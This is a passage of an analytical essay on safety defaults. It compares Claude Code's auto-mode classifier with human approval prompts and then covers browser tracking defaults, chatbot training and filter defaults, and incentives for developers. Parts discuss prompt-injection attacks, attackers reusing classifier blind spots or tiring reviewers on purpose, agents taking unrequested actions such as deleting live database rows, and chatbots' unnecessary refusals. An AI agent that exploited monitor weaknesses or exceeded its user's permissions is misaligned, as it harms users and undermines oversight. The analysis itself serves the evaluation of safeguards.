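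When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, so a user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

| Date in 2026 | Who got auto mode |
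|---|---|
| 24 March | Team customers, as an optional preview |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users, as an option |
| 14 August | Paid individual plans and the Team plan, by default |
| Autumn | Other business customers, by default |

The August change took effect on schedule, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Anthropic kept Manual mode as the default for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. Manual mode was still their default in late September. From version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode whatever the customer's plan, though administrators can still choose another starting mode.

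According to Anthropic, the new default does not replace a different starting mode that a user has already saved, though Claude Code shows a one-time prompt offering to switch. For users still in Manual mode, the approval prompt for a shell command may also include a new option that approves the command and turns on auto mode for the rest of the session.

### Anthropic's evidence

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure means little by itself. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99.9% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concerned routine commands. It is more informative that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. They evidently do object to some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

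Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

The main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

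Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have added almost nothing in this test, raising the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Attention also fell as the prompts accumulated. About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests that are nearly always harmless. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who click fastest also reach their fiftieth prompt soonest,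 which could explain some of the drop unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

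The gap in real use is much smaller than the experiment suggests. The testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, but serious harm was only 2.6 times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions. The comparison between real sessions is also weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. Counting only flagged sessions could also distort the result. If the safety systems flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's rate of serious harm.

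### Retention times catch rate

A default that asks the user to approve actions protects only people who keep it on and notice the danger. Its protection is roughly the share of sessions that keep the default multiplied by the share of dangerous actions that users catch. In Anthropic's figures, about 75% of sessions kept the old default and users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the default stopped about 10% of them.

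| Default | Retention | Catch rate | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, all testers | 75% | 13.6% | 10% |
| Asking, early in a session | 75% | 17% | 13% |
| Asking, after 50 prompts | 75% | 5% | 4% |
| Auto mode, if equally many sessions keep it | 75% | 89% | 67% |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- It treats every session outside bypass mode as one in which Claude Code asked about each risky action. Many of those sessions had rules that skipped some prompts, and some were already in auto mode, so the true retention of the old default was below 75%.
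- It assumes that dangerous commands were equally common with and without prompts. Sessions in bypass mode may have run longer and so included more of them. Some of those sessions, however, ran on isolated machines where a mistake did little damage.
- It counts bypass mode as no protection at all, although a sandbox or the agent's own caution could still have prevented harm.
- It assumes that developers at work are as careless as the paid testers.

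The 10% is a rough guess, but it is still useful for comparing the two ways the old default failed. If nobody had ever used bypass mode, which switches the prompts off, the protection would have risen only from 10% to 13.6%. Inattention to the prompts did far more damage, so a campaign to keep them on would have achieved very little.

It is unknown how many users keep auto mode on, because Anthropic published its figures a week before the change in default. But auto mode's catch rate is 89% and the old default's was 10%, so auto mode would match the old default even if only about 11% of sessions kept it on and the rest had no protection.

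### Reasons to doubt the numbers

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when its agents run longer without stopping, because longer runs generally use more of what it sells. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). In its *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and having three pull requests by morning. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the safety figures wrong, but an outside group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

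The test was also artificial in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and a developer whose own database was in danger would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in everyday work may look like a sensible next step.

That last point also affects the classifier's score, because a command chosen for being obviously dangerous should be fairly easy for a model to recognise. Anthropic's own March account of the classifier's errors describes harder cases. The classifier usually recognises that an action is risky, but sometimes wrongly decides that the user has agreed to it. It also blocks some harmless actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a person who carefully approves every action.

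A reviewing model may also make the same mistake for many users, while a tired developer's lapse affects one project. An attacker who finds a kind of request that the classifier misjudges could then reuse it against many of those users. Anthropic tries to make this harder by hiding the agent's explanations, and the web pages and files it has read, from the classifier, so that an attacker who has taken over the agent can't easily use them to influence the classifier's decision.

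Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to measure how well auto mode resists prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode. The same test gives better evidence for automatic review in OpenAI's Codex, where a similar mode cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Neither result compares automatic review with human review.

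### What independent researchers found

Several outside studies support the claim that people approve actions carelessly, though none repeats Anthropic's experiment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review.

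Neither careful code review nor knowledge of the risks seemed to help much. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

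These figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. They also look less alarming when broken down by type of action. The share of respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If most developers usually look at what they approve, a catch rate of 13.6% seems surprisingly low.

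Users may read a permission prompt without understanding what it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In about 80 other reports, the user had turned on a setting that approved everything automatically. These reports can't show how often agents damage files.

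Field evidence also suggests that people become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of work by Devin, another coding agent. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Some of the more lenient reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agent more, but the paper found that their comments fit declining effort better. However, reviewing finished code differs from approving a command, and reviewers usually have more time for it.

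The most direct comparison of permission systems suggests that people are much more capable of supervising an AI assistant. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

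| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules the user had written in advance | About 40% | 10.9 |

People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, over four times the rate in Anthropic's test. They had only 18 plain-language prompts to answer, and the study took about 11 minutes, so they had little time to tire. The two tests also counted different kinds of actions. Someone who lets the assistant buy travel insurance may want the insurance, but hardly anybody wants a command that destroys their work. Using 59.6% as the catch rate would raise the estimate for a default that asks from 10% to 45%, still below the 67% for auto mode at the same retention.

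In the second group, the model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but participants then approved 46% of them, so the weak point was the human decision. Auto mode partly avoids this problem because a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route, although it sometimes asks the user for permission instead.

Writing rules in advance did worst, mainly because people avoided committing themselves. For each category of action they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. That is a good reason to be wary of a "don't ask again" button, which can turn a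 single approval given out of fatigue into a lasting permission.

### Why Chrome could ask less often

Google and Anthropic both decided that a prompt works only if people rarely see it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model, in which a reviewer who tires with each request provides less safety if the system asks about everything. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft likewise argues that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. The report also cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers might tire reviewers on purpose.

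But the two companies reduced their prompts in very different ways. By 2026 few public websites still used plain HTTP, so Chrome rarely had to warn users. At fewer than one warning a week, the median Chrome user would take about a year to see 50. A developer using Claude Code in Manual mode could see 50 prompts in a day, and by their 50th prompt Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands.

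Dangerous sites became rare because website operators changed them. Coding agents' commands are unlikely to become rare, because running commands is much of what people buy these agents for, and a more capable agent can run more of them. Anthropic therefore kept the decisions about whether to run commands but changed who makes most of them.

Chrome can also detect exactly which pages need a warning, because an HTTPS connection either succeeds or fails. No similar test can separate safe commands from dangerous ones. Deleting a folder may be routine cleanup or a disaster, depending on what is in it and what the user intended.

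The closest equivalent to widespread HTTPS would be an environment where most commands can do little harm, for example because a sandbox limits what they can reach or because the user can undo them. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more freedom, and more than half of those who answered wanted limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to reverse them. A default sandbox would therefore have followed Chrome's example more closely than a second model does. It would also have inconvenienced users somewhat, because they would have had to adjust the sandbox whenever a task needed something outside it.

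### Safer or looser?

Ganglani (2026), a developer, argues in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that the new default "quietly loosened" the safety of any team that updated. "Loosened" is clearly accurate in one sense, because an agent that used to stop before running a command or connecting to the internet can now often proceed without anyone's approval. "Quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead and Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default applies. But a notice is easy to miss, and a software update could change the starting mode for a company that had never set one.

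A deeper argument for the "looser" reading is that only the user knows what they meant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that requests to agents are often too vague for any model to work out what the user would allow, so a person has to supply the missing information. It also points out that all 21 commercial agents it reviewed in April 2026 kept a human involved in security decisions. That second argument has weakened since Claude Code, one of the 21, stopped asking about most actions by default. The first is still persuasive, particularly as Anthropic says its classifier's typical mistake is to misjudge what the user agreed to.

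Users may also lose some understanding of what the agent is doing. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little information or control. Claude Code lets users add to the classifier's rules, but someone who accepts the default has no particular reason to look at them.

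The "safer" reading compares auto mode with what people did under the old default, which was to turn the prompts off or approve nearly everything. This is the better comparison for most users, because prompts offer little protection when people don't read them carefully. Auto mode would still be safer by this comparison if Anthropic's numbers were far too favourable to it. Even if the classifier caught only half of dangerous commands, and real developers caught twice as many as the testers did, auto mode would stop nearly twice as many as the prompts would, assuming users kept the two defaults on at the same rate.

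Making auto mode the default does less for the people at greatest risk. Someone who had saved bypass mode as their starting mode stays in it unless they accept Anthropic's one-time offer to change it, and anyone can still turn it on with the switch at startup. The new default mostly moved people who still saw permission prompts, so how much safety it adds depends on how badly they were reviewing them. Auto mode is looser for a developer who did check each command, but they can go back to Manual mode.

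In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may review these changes more attentively if they have not already answered 50 routine prompts that day, but none of these studies tested that.

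## When a safe default costs the developer revenue or capability

Anthropic gave up little by switching Claude Code to auto mode, since users got fewer interruptions and agents could work for longer. Other safe defaults mean less money or data, either for the company that sets the default or for others that profit from the less safe setting. Browser makers faced this problem when they tried to limit tracking by advertisers.

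### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a line that a browser could add to its requests, asking websites and advertising networks not to follow the user from site to site. It didn't block any tracking, so a company could ignore the request, and the user usually couldn't tell whether it had.

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10* quotes Dean Hachamovitch, who was in charge of the browser, predicting that consumers would favour products designed for privacy over ones designed to gather data. Microsoft's *To Track or Not to Track?* (2012) cited a survey in which 68% of respondents were "Not OK" with targeted advertising.

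The advertising industry objected. *"Do Not Track" Set to "On" By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012), published the same day by the trade body IAB, warned that the default would harm publishers in particular. ANA, the American advertisers' association, said Microsoft had "acted irresponsibly" by moving without the industry's agreement. In October the Digital Advertising Alliance, which ran the industry's self-regulation scheme, told companies that they could ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10 and that the bodies enforcing the scheme would not penalise them (Out-Law News, 2012).

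The alliance argued that an automatic signal expressed the browser maker's choice rather than the user's. This argument has some merit, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, had also said that the signal should require an explicit instruction. But sending no signal by default is equally the browser maker's choice, and the advertisers were willing to benefit from that default.

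Part of the industry also wanted exceptions for people who had turned the signal on themselves. The Direct Marketing Association's representative asked W3C to let advertisers keep using these people's data for marketing. Roy Fielding of Adobe replied that these users were trying to turn off exactly that use.

Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in April 2015. The latest draft of the standard required the signal to reflect the user's deliberate choice, and Microsoft (2015) feared that websites would cite the default as a reason not to honour the signal. MediaPost's *Microsoft Stops Turning On Do-Not-Track Commands* concluded that the 2012 decision had backfired by giving advertising companies an excuse to ignore the signal.

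Turning Do Not Track on by default probably did give websites an excuse to ignore it, but the signal did not recover once the excuse was gone. W3C closed the working group in January 2019, and its final note, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, recorded too little deployment to justify going further. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in late 2024 because websites largely ignored it, according to BetaNews' *Mozilla removes Do Not Track setting from Firefox and suggests an alternative* (2024). Mozilla pointed users to Global Privacy Control, a similar signal that has legal force in some places.

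### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the browser so it can recognise the browser later. A third-party cookie comes from another organisation with content on the page, such as an advertising network. If one network supplies adverts to both a pharmacy's website and a newspaper's, it can recognise a customer on both and advertise the medicine they viewed next to the news. HTTPS does not prevent this, because the network has its own encrypted connection to the browser.

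Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default for all users in September 2019, as Mozilla announced in *Today’s Firefox Blocks Third-Party Tracking Cookies and Cryptomining by Default*. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in March 2020. *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, from the team behind Safari's WebKit engine, says this was a smaller change than it seemed because restrictions added since 2017 already blocked most third-party cookies.

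Apple and Mozilla did not need advertisers to cooperate, since an ad network cannot read a cookie that the browser does not store or send. They also had little revenue to lose, because Apple earned most of its money from devices and Mozilla from deals with search engines.

In January 2020 Google said that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies over two years, according to Sophos. It planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to let advertisers target and measure advertisements without following individuals. Google repeatedly delayed the change, eventually to early 2025, and then decided in July 2024 to keep the cookies (Fortune, 2024). In April 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Chrome would not add a separate prompt about them either. Chrome still blocks them by default in Incognito mode.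 In October 2025 Google retired most of the replacement tools, citing low adoption (*Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

Google's advertising income is probably only part of the reason Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had objected that Google's plan to remove them was anticompetitive, because rival advertising companies would have lost data about users while Google could still collect plenty on its own search engine and on YouTube. It is therefore unclear whether Google would have lost overall. The CMA had good reasons to object, but its objection helped to keep the less private default in place.

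| Default | Who set it | Who stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track on, Internet Explorer 10 | Microsoft | Advertising companies and publishers | They could ignore it, and Microsoft dropped it |
| Tracking cookies blocked, Firefox and Safari | Mozilla and Apple | Advertising companies and publishers | It lasted |
| Third-party cookies blocked, Chrome | Google planned it | Publishers, rival advertising companies and perhaps Google | Google abandoned it |

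The best evidence on what publishers would have lost comes from a trial that Google ran under the CMA's supervision. Google randomly assigned Chrome users to keep third-party cookies, lose them, or have the Privacy Sandbox instead. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* reports that, across 200 million advertisement views from the trial, removing the cookies cut publishers' advertising revenue by about 35%, and by about 66% in the European Union. The Privacy Sandbox recovered only about 4% of the loss. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation, an industry body, helped fund the research. PPC Land reported that the CMA found a similar drop of around 30% in revenue per view, even with the Privacy Sandbox, but this isn't really independent confirmation because both results come from the same testing programme.

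Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In September 2020 Apple extended its block to every browser on the iPhone. The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 ad views a month from early 2020 into late 2021 and compared iPhone users with Android users. Publishers' revenue per view fell temporarily on iPhones and rose temporarily on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people.

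These results can both be right. An experiment that lasts a few months measures the loss before advertisers have adapted. It also lets advertisers shift their spending to users who still have cookies, which makes users without them look less valuable than they would be if nobody had cookies. But Kircher and colleagues point to restrictions on advertising to children, which applied across platforms, so advertisers could not move their spending elsewhere. The supply of free content fell after those restrictions and did not recover. This makes it hard to predict what a block in Chrome would have done.

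Kircher and colleagues attribute the recovery on iPhones to new tracking methods that got around Apple's block. If they are right, publishers got their income back partly because users lost some of their protection.

### Training on conversations

AI developers have moved their defaults in both directions. The table lists six changes.

| Date | What changed by default | Direction | What came before |
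|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Google's newest Gemini models came without adjustable filters for outside developers | Looser | Developers could already turn the filters down |
| May 2025 | Anthropic put weapons filters on its strongest Claude model | Stricter | Its own tests and a written commitment |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic began training on consumers' chats unless they objected | Looser | Rivals already did so |
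| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Stricter | A lawsuit over a teenager's death |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT began estimating users' ages | Stricter | A lawsuit over a teenager's death and a federal inquiry |
| April 2026 | GitHub began training on individuals' Copilot data unless they objected | Looser | "Established industry practices" |

Training on users' conversations is the closest match to third-party cookies, because the company that sets the default also wants the data. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they had opted in. New terms that year allowed it unless the user opted out.

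Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the use of people's chats to train its models as the user's choice. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up and could put off the decision until 8 October 2025, after which they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of the usual 30 days. The terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, but not business, government or education customers.

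So users had to answer, but one answer was already filled in, and the organ-donation experiment suggests that this can greatly affect what people choose. Anthropic has not published how many people switched the setting off.

Anthropic said it wanted the data to improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag innocent conversations. If the data would improve detection, the more private default reduces safety as well as capability, though Anthropic gave no figures for either effect.

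Anthropic did not mention competitors when it announced the change, but OpenAI and Google already trained on chats by default. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* called it surprising that Anthropic had held out. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. The researchers collected the main policies in May 2025, before Anthropic's change, so they either updated their finding on Anthropic later or read its old policy differently from Wheeler.

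GitHub was more open about following the market. From 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out, an approach that it said "aligns with established industry practices". It had already trained on data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, and reported, without giving a figure, that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions. People who had refused to share data for product improvement kept that setting, and business customers were exempt.

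By September 2026, most major chatbots trained on consumer conversations by default unless the user opted out, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among those that used chats for training. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 still let users control the setting.

### Filters and refusals

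A filter uses extra computing power, because another model has to read each conversation. The developer also loses goodwill when the filter blocks a harmless request. In early 2025, Anthropic published measurements of both effects for a set of filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 computer-written attempts to trick the model, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

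The filters also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that was about 19 extra refusals, a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier version had refused far too often to be usable.

Anthropic turned the filters on in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy had committed it to stronger protection once a model might substantially help someone make such a weapon, and it could no longer rule that out through testing. In January 2026 it described a design that needs less computing, in which a quick check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a model that needs more. The design added about 1% to the computing required and refused about 0.05% of harmless requests.

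For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, cutting the filters' overhead from 23.7% to 1% would save about $227 million a year. With 100 million harmless requests a day, it would also refuse about 330,000 fewer of them daily. These figures are only illustrations, and the two refusal rates come from different samples. Still, the cost of the filters fell a lot, as the cost of HTTPS did after 2015. But most websites switched to HTTPS after certificates had become free, while Anthropic adopted its filters when they were expensive and then had a strong reason to make them cheaper.

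These filters cover a narrow subject that few customers ask about. A default that affects conversations about health, sex or violence will inconvenience many more people. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused requests unnecessarily, and it advertised the new ones as an improvement. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that restrictions added to ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems, and he announced plans to relax them.

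Filter defaults also depend on how the customer reaches the model. Users of Google's Gemini app get the filters Google has chosen. Companies that build products on Gemini can adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Since September 2024, Google has shipped new models to these companies with those filters off by default. Some protections, such as those against material that endangers children, stay on regardless.

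Microsoft made the opposite choice when it sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service. It filtered prompts and answers by default, and customers needed its approval to turn the filters off completely. Two large companies selling similar products to similar customers chose different defaults, which suggests that competition does not determine the choice. A business customer may even prefer to start with no filters, since a hospital and a game studio need different ones, but the customer then has to remember to turn on the ones it needs.

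### Protections for minors

Age-based defaults became stricter after families went to court. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters. A year later the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It was giving up part of its audience, though its chief executive said minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

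In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI. The company has denied responsibility for the death. In September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month and said it would also estimate users' ages. It rolled out age estimation to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026.

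ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as their stated age, how old the account is and the time of day they are usually active. If it concludes that someone is probably under 18, it limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. OpenAI said it would use the safer version when it was unsure. An adult who gets this version by mistake can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

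Those mistakes are the main drawback for the developer, and the share of restricted users who are adults depends on how common teenagers are. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 users are teenagers, and its system recognises 90% of them but also misjudges 5% of adults. It will restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users are adults. If only 20 of the 1,000 were teenagers, the same system would restrict 18 teenagers and 49 adults. Most of the restricted users would then be adults, and some might leave rather than send a stranger a photograph of their face.

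Age estimation can also help a developer commercially, because it lets the developer loosen the default for adults while tightening it for teenagers. Without it, a chatbot needs one set of rules for everyone, which will be too loose for some teenagers or too strict for most adults. Altman's plan to relax ChatGPT's restrictions relied on separating the two groups. The plan included erotica for verified adults, which OpenAI later postponed.

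Claude's consumer terms require users to be adults, so Anthropic needs to identify minors to exclude them. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that since July 2026 it may ask users to confirm their age or identity. Knowing users' ages would also help developers keep children's chats out of training data. King and colleagues found that four of the six developers they studied appeared to train on such chats.

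### Two developers and one default

A developer might avoid a safe default, even if its staff think it is right, for fear of losing customers to a competitor. Suppose two developers, A and B, each make $100 million a year from similar chatbots, and a stricter default would protect some users but annoy others. If only A adopts it, customers worth $20 million a year move to B. If both adopt it, the annoyed customers have nowhere better to go, so neither developer loses revenue.

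If B does not adopt the default, A makes $80 million by adopting it and $100 million by not adopting it. If B does adopt it, A makes $100 million by adopting it and $120 million by not adopting it. A therefore makes $20 million more without the default, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither adopts it.

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But here the developers make $100 million each whether both adopt the default or neither does. The losses fall on the users and outsiders whom the default would have protected. So an agreement would cost the developers nothing, but they have no financial reason to seek one.

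The next table changes one assumption at a time. It gives A's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Neither adopts | Only A adopts | Only B adopts | Both adopt | Does A adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 80 | 120 | 100 | No |
| Half as many customers leave | 100 | 90 | 110 | 100 | No |
| Lawsuits cost 30 a year without the default | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | Yes |
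| Customers worth 25 prefer the safer product | 100 | 105 | 95 | 100 | Yes |
| Half as many leave, lawsuits cost 6, and customers worth 6 prefer safety | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | Yes |

Lowering the cost is not enough to make A adopt the default, because A would only be indifferent even if no customers left. Free certificates had a similar limit. But a lower cost makes other pressures more effective. In the last row, lawsuits and safety-minded customers are each far too weak to outweigh a loss of $20 million, but together they outweigh a loss of $10 million.

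Liability works here only if its expected cost is more than the $20 million a developer gains by holding out. The $30 million in the table could be a one-in-ten chance each year of a $300 million judgment, but a start-up that could not pay it might ignore the risk.

A rule that both developers have to follow removes the middle columns, so each makes $100 million with the default on. Someone has to enforce the rule, however, because a developer that secretly broke it would make $120 million. Enforcement is easier for a switch than for a trained refusal, which can weaken a little with each new model without anyone deciding to weaken it.

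The example fits some real cases better than others. Before its 2025 change, Anthropic was roughly in the "only A adopts" position, with a more private default than its main competitors. But few people leave a chatbot because its developer doesn't train on their conversations. The loss comes later, if competitors use the extra data to build better products. Nobody outside the companies knows how large that loss is, and Anthropic may have wanted the data regardless of what its rivals did.

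The age protections fit the row about lawsuits fairly well, because OpenAI and Character.AI both acted after families sued them. The cookie research also provides a real example of holding out. When advertisers could no longer track iPhone users in the old way, they temporarily paid more to reach people on desktop computers.

Blocking cookies in Firefox and Safari mostly took money from other companies, and it may even have attracted users to the browsers. They are therefore a poor precedent for AI developers, because a developer that chooses not to train on conversations gives up data it could use itself.

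### When the safe default brings in money

Some customers will pay for protection, which the example's fixed $20 million leaves out. Anthropic and GitHub both exempted business customers when they began training on individuals' data by default. A law firm or a bank would be reluctant to put confidential documents into a product that might be trained on them, so a developer that trained on business data by default would probably lose more in contracts than it gained from better models.

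Ordinary consumers have been less persuasive. They say in surveys that they want protection, but there is little evidence that they act on this. Microsoft reported in 2012 that 75% of PC users wanted Do Not Track switched on, yet less than 1% of Firefox users turned on HTTPS-Only Mode, and no figures show that Anthropic gained many customers from its more private default before 2025. One reason is that consumers rarely know what the default is. King and colleagues found that developers spread the relevant information over several documents, at least six in OpenAI's case, so even someone who cared would struggle to compare products.

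The threat of lawsuits is a more reliable incentive when the harm is severe and the victim is identifiable. A grieving family can describe what a chatbot told their child, but a person whose conversation went into a training set usually can't show what harm it did, or even that the developer used it. This may explain why protections for minors became stricter in the same months that training defaults became looser.

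Companies may also overestimate the cost of a default before they try it. Anthropic's weapons filters became much cheaper to run within a year, and publishers' revenue per view from iPhones recovered. But the people who would gain most from learning the real cost often don't decide whether to try the default. A developer can also satisfy its business customers by selling the protective setting as part of the business plan, while keeping the less protective setting as the default on the free plan.

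## Who could press AI developers as browsers pressed websites

When Chrome labelled HTTP pages "Not secure", Google set the default and websites did most of the work of switching to HTTPS. An AI developer usually sets its product's defaults itself and also bears any resulting loss of customers, data or capability. So it may not adopt a safe default that brings large losses unless somebody else presses it to.

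Browser makers could press websites because they had three powers:

- They could check automatically whether a site used HTTPS.
- They could show the result to the site's visitors.
- They could withhold service, by denying the site new features or by stopping visitors on their way in.

EFF could check websites too, but few visitors saw its scorecard, and it had nothing to withhold.

### Why safety is harder to check than a certificate

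A browser checks a certificate in a fraction of a second, and the certificate either passes or fails. Some AI defaults are nearly as easy to check. A tester could install a coding agent on a clean computer, leave every setting alone, and have it run a script that tries to write a file outside the project folder and open a network connection, then record whether each attempt works. Defaults can differ between versions and subscription plans, as Claude Code's starting mode did between plans for part of 2026, so the tester would have to repeat the test for each one, which is tedious but can be automated.

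Trained behaviour is much harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot answers fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous requests of some kind, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. A person or another model has to judge each answer, and the evaluator has to start again with each new version of the chatbot. Even then, the result covers only requests like the ones tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

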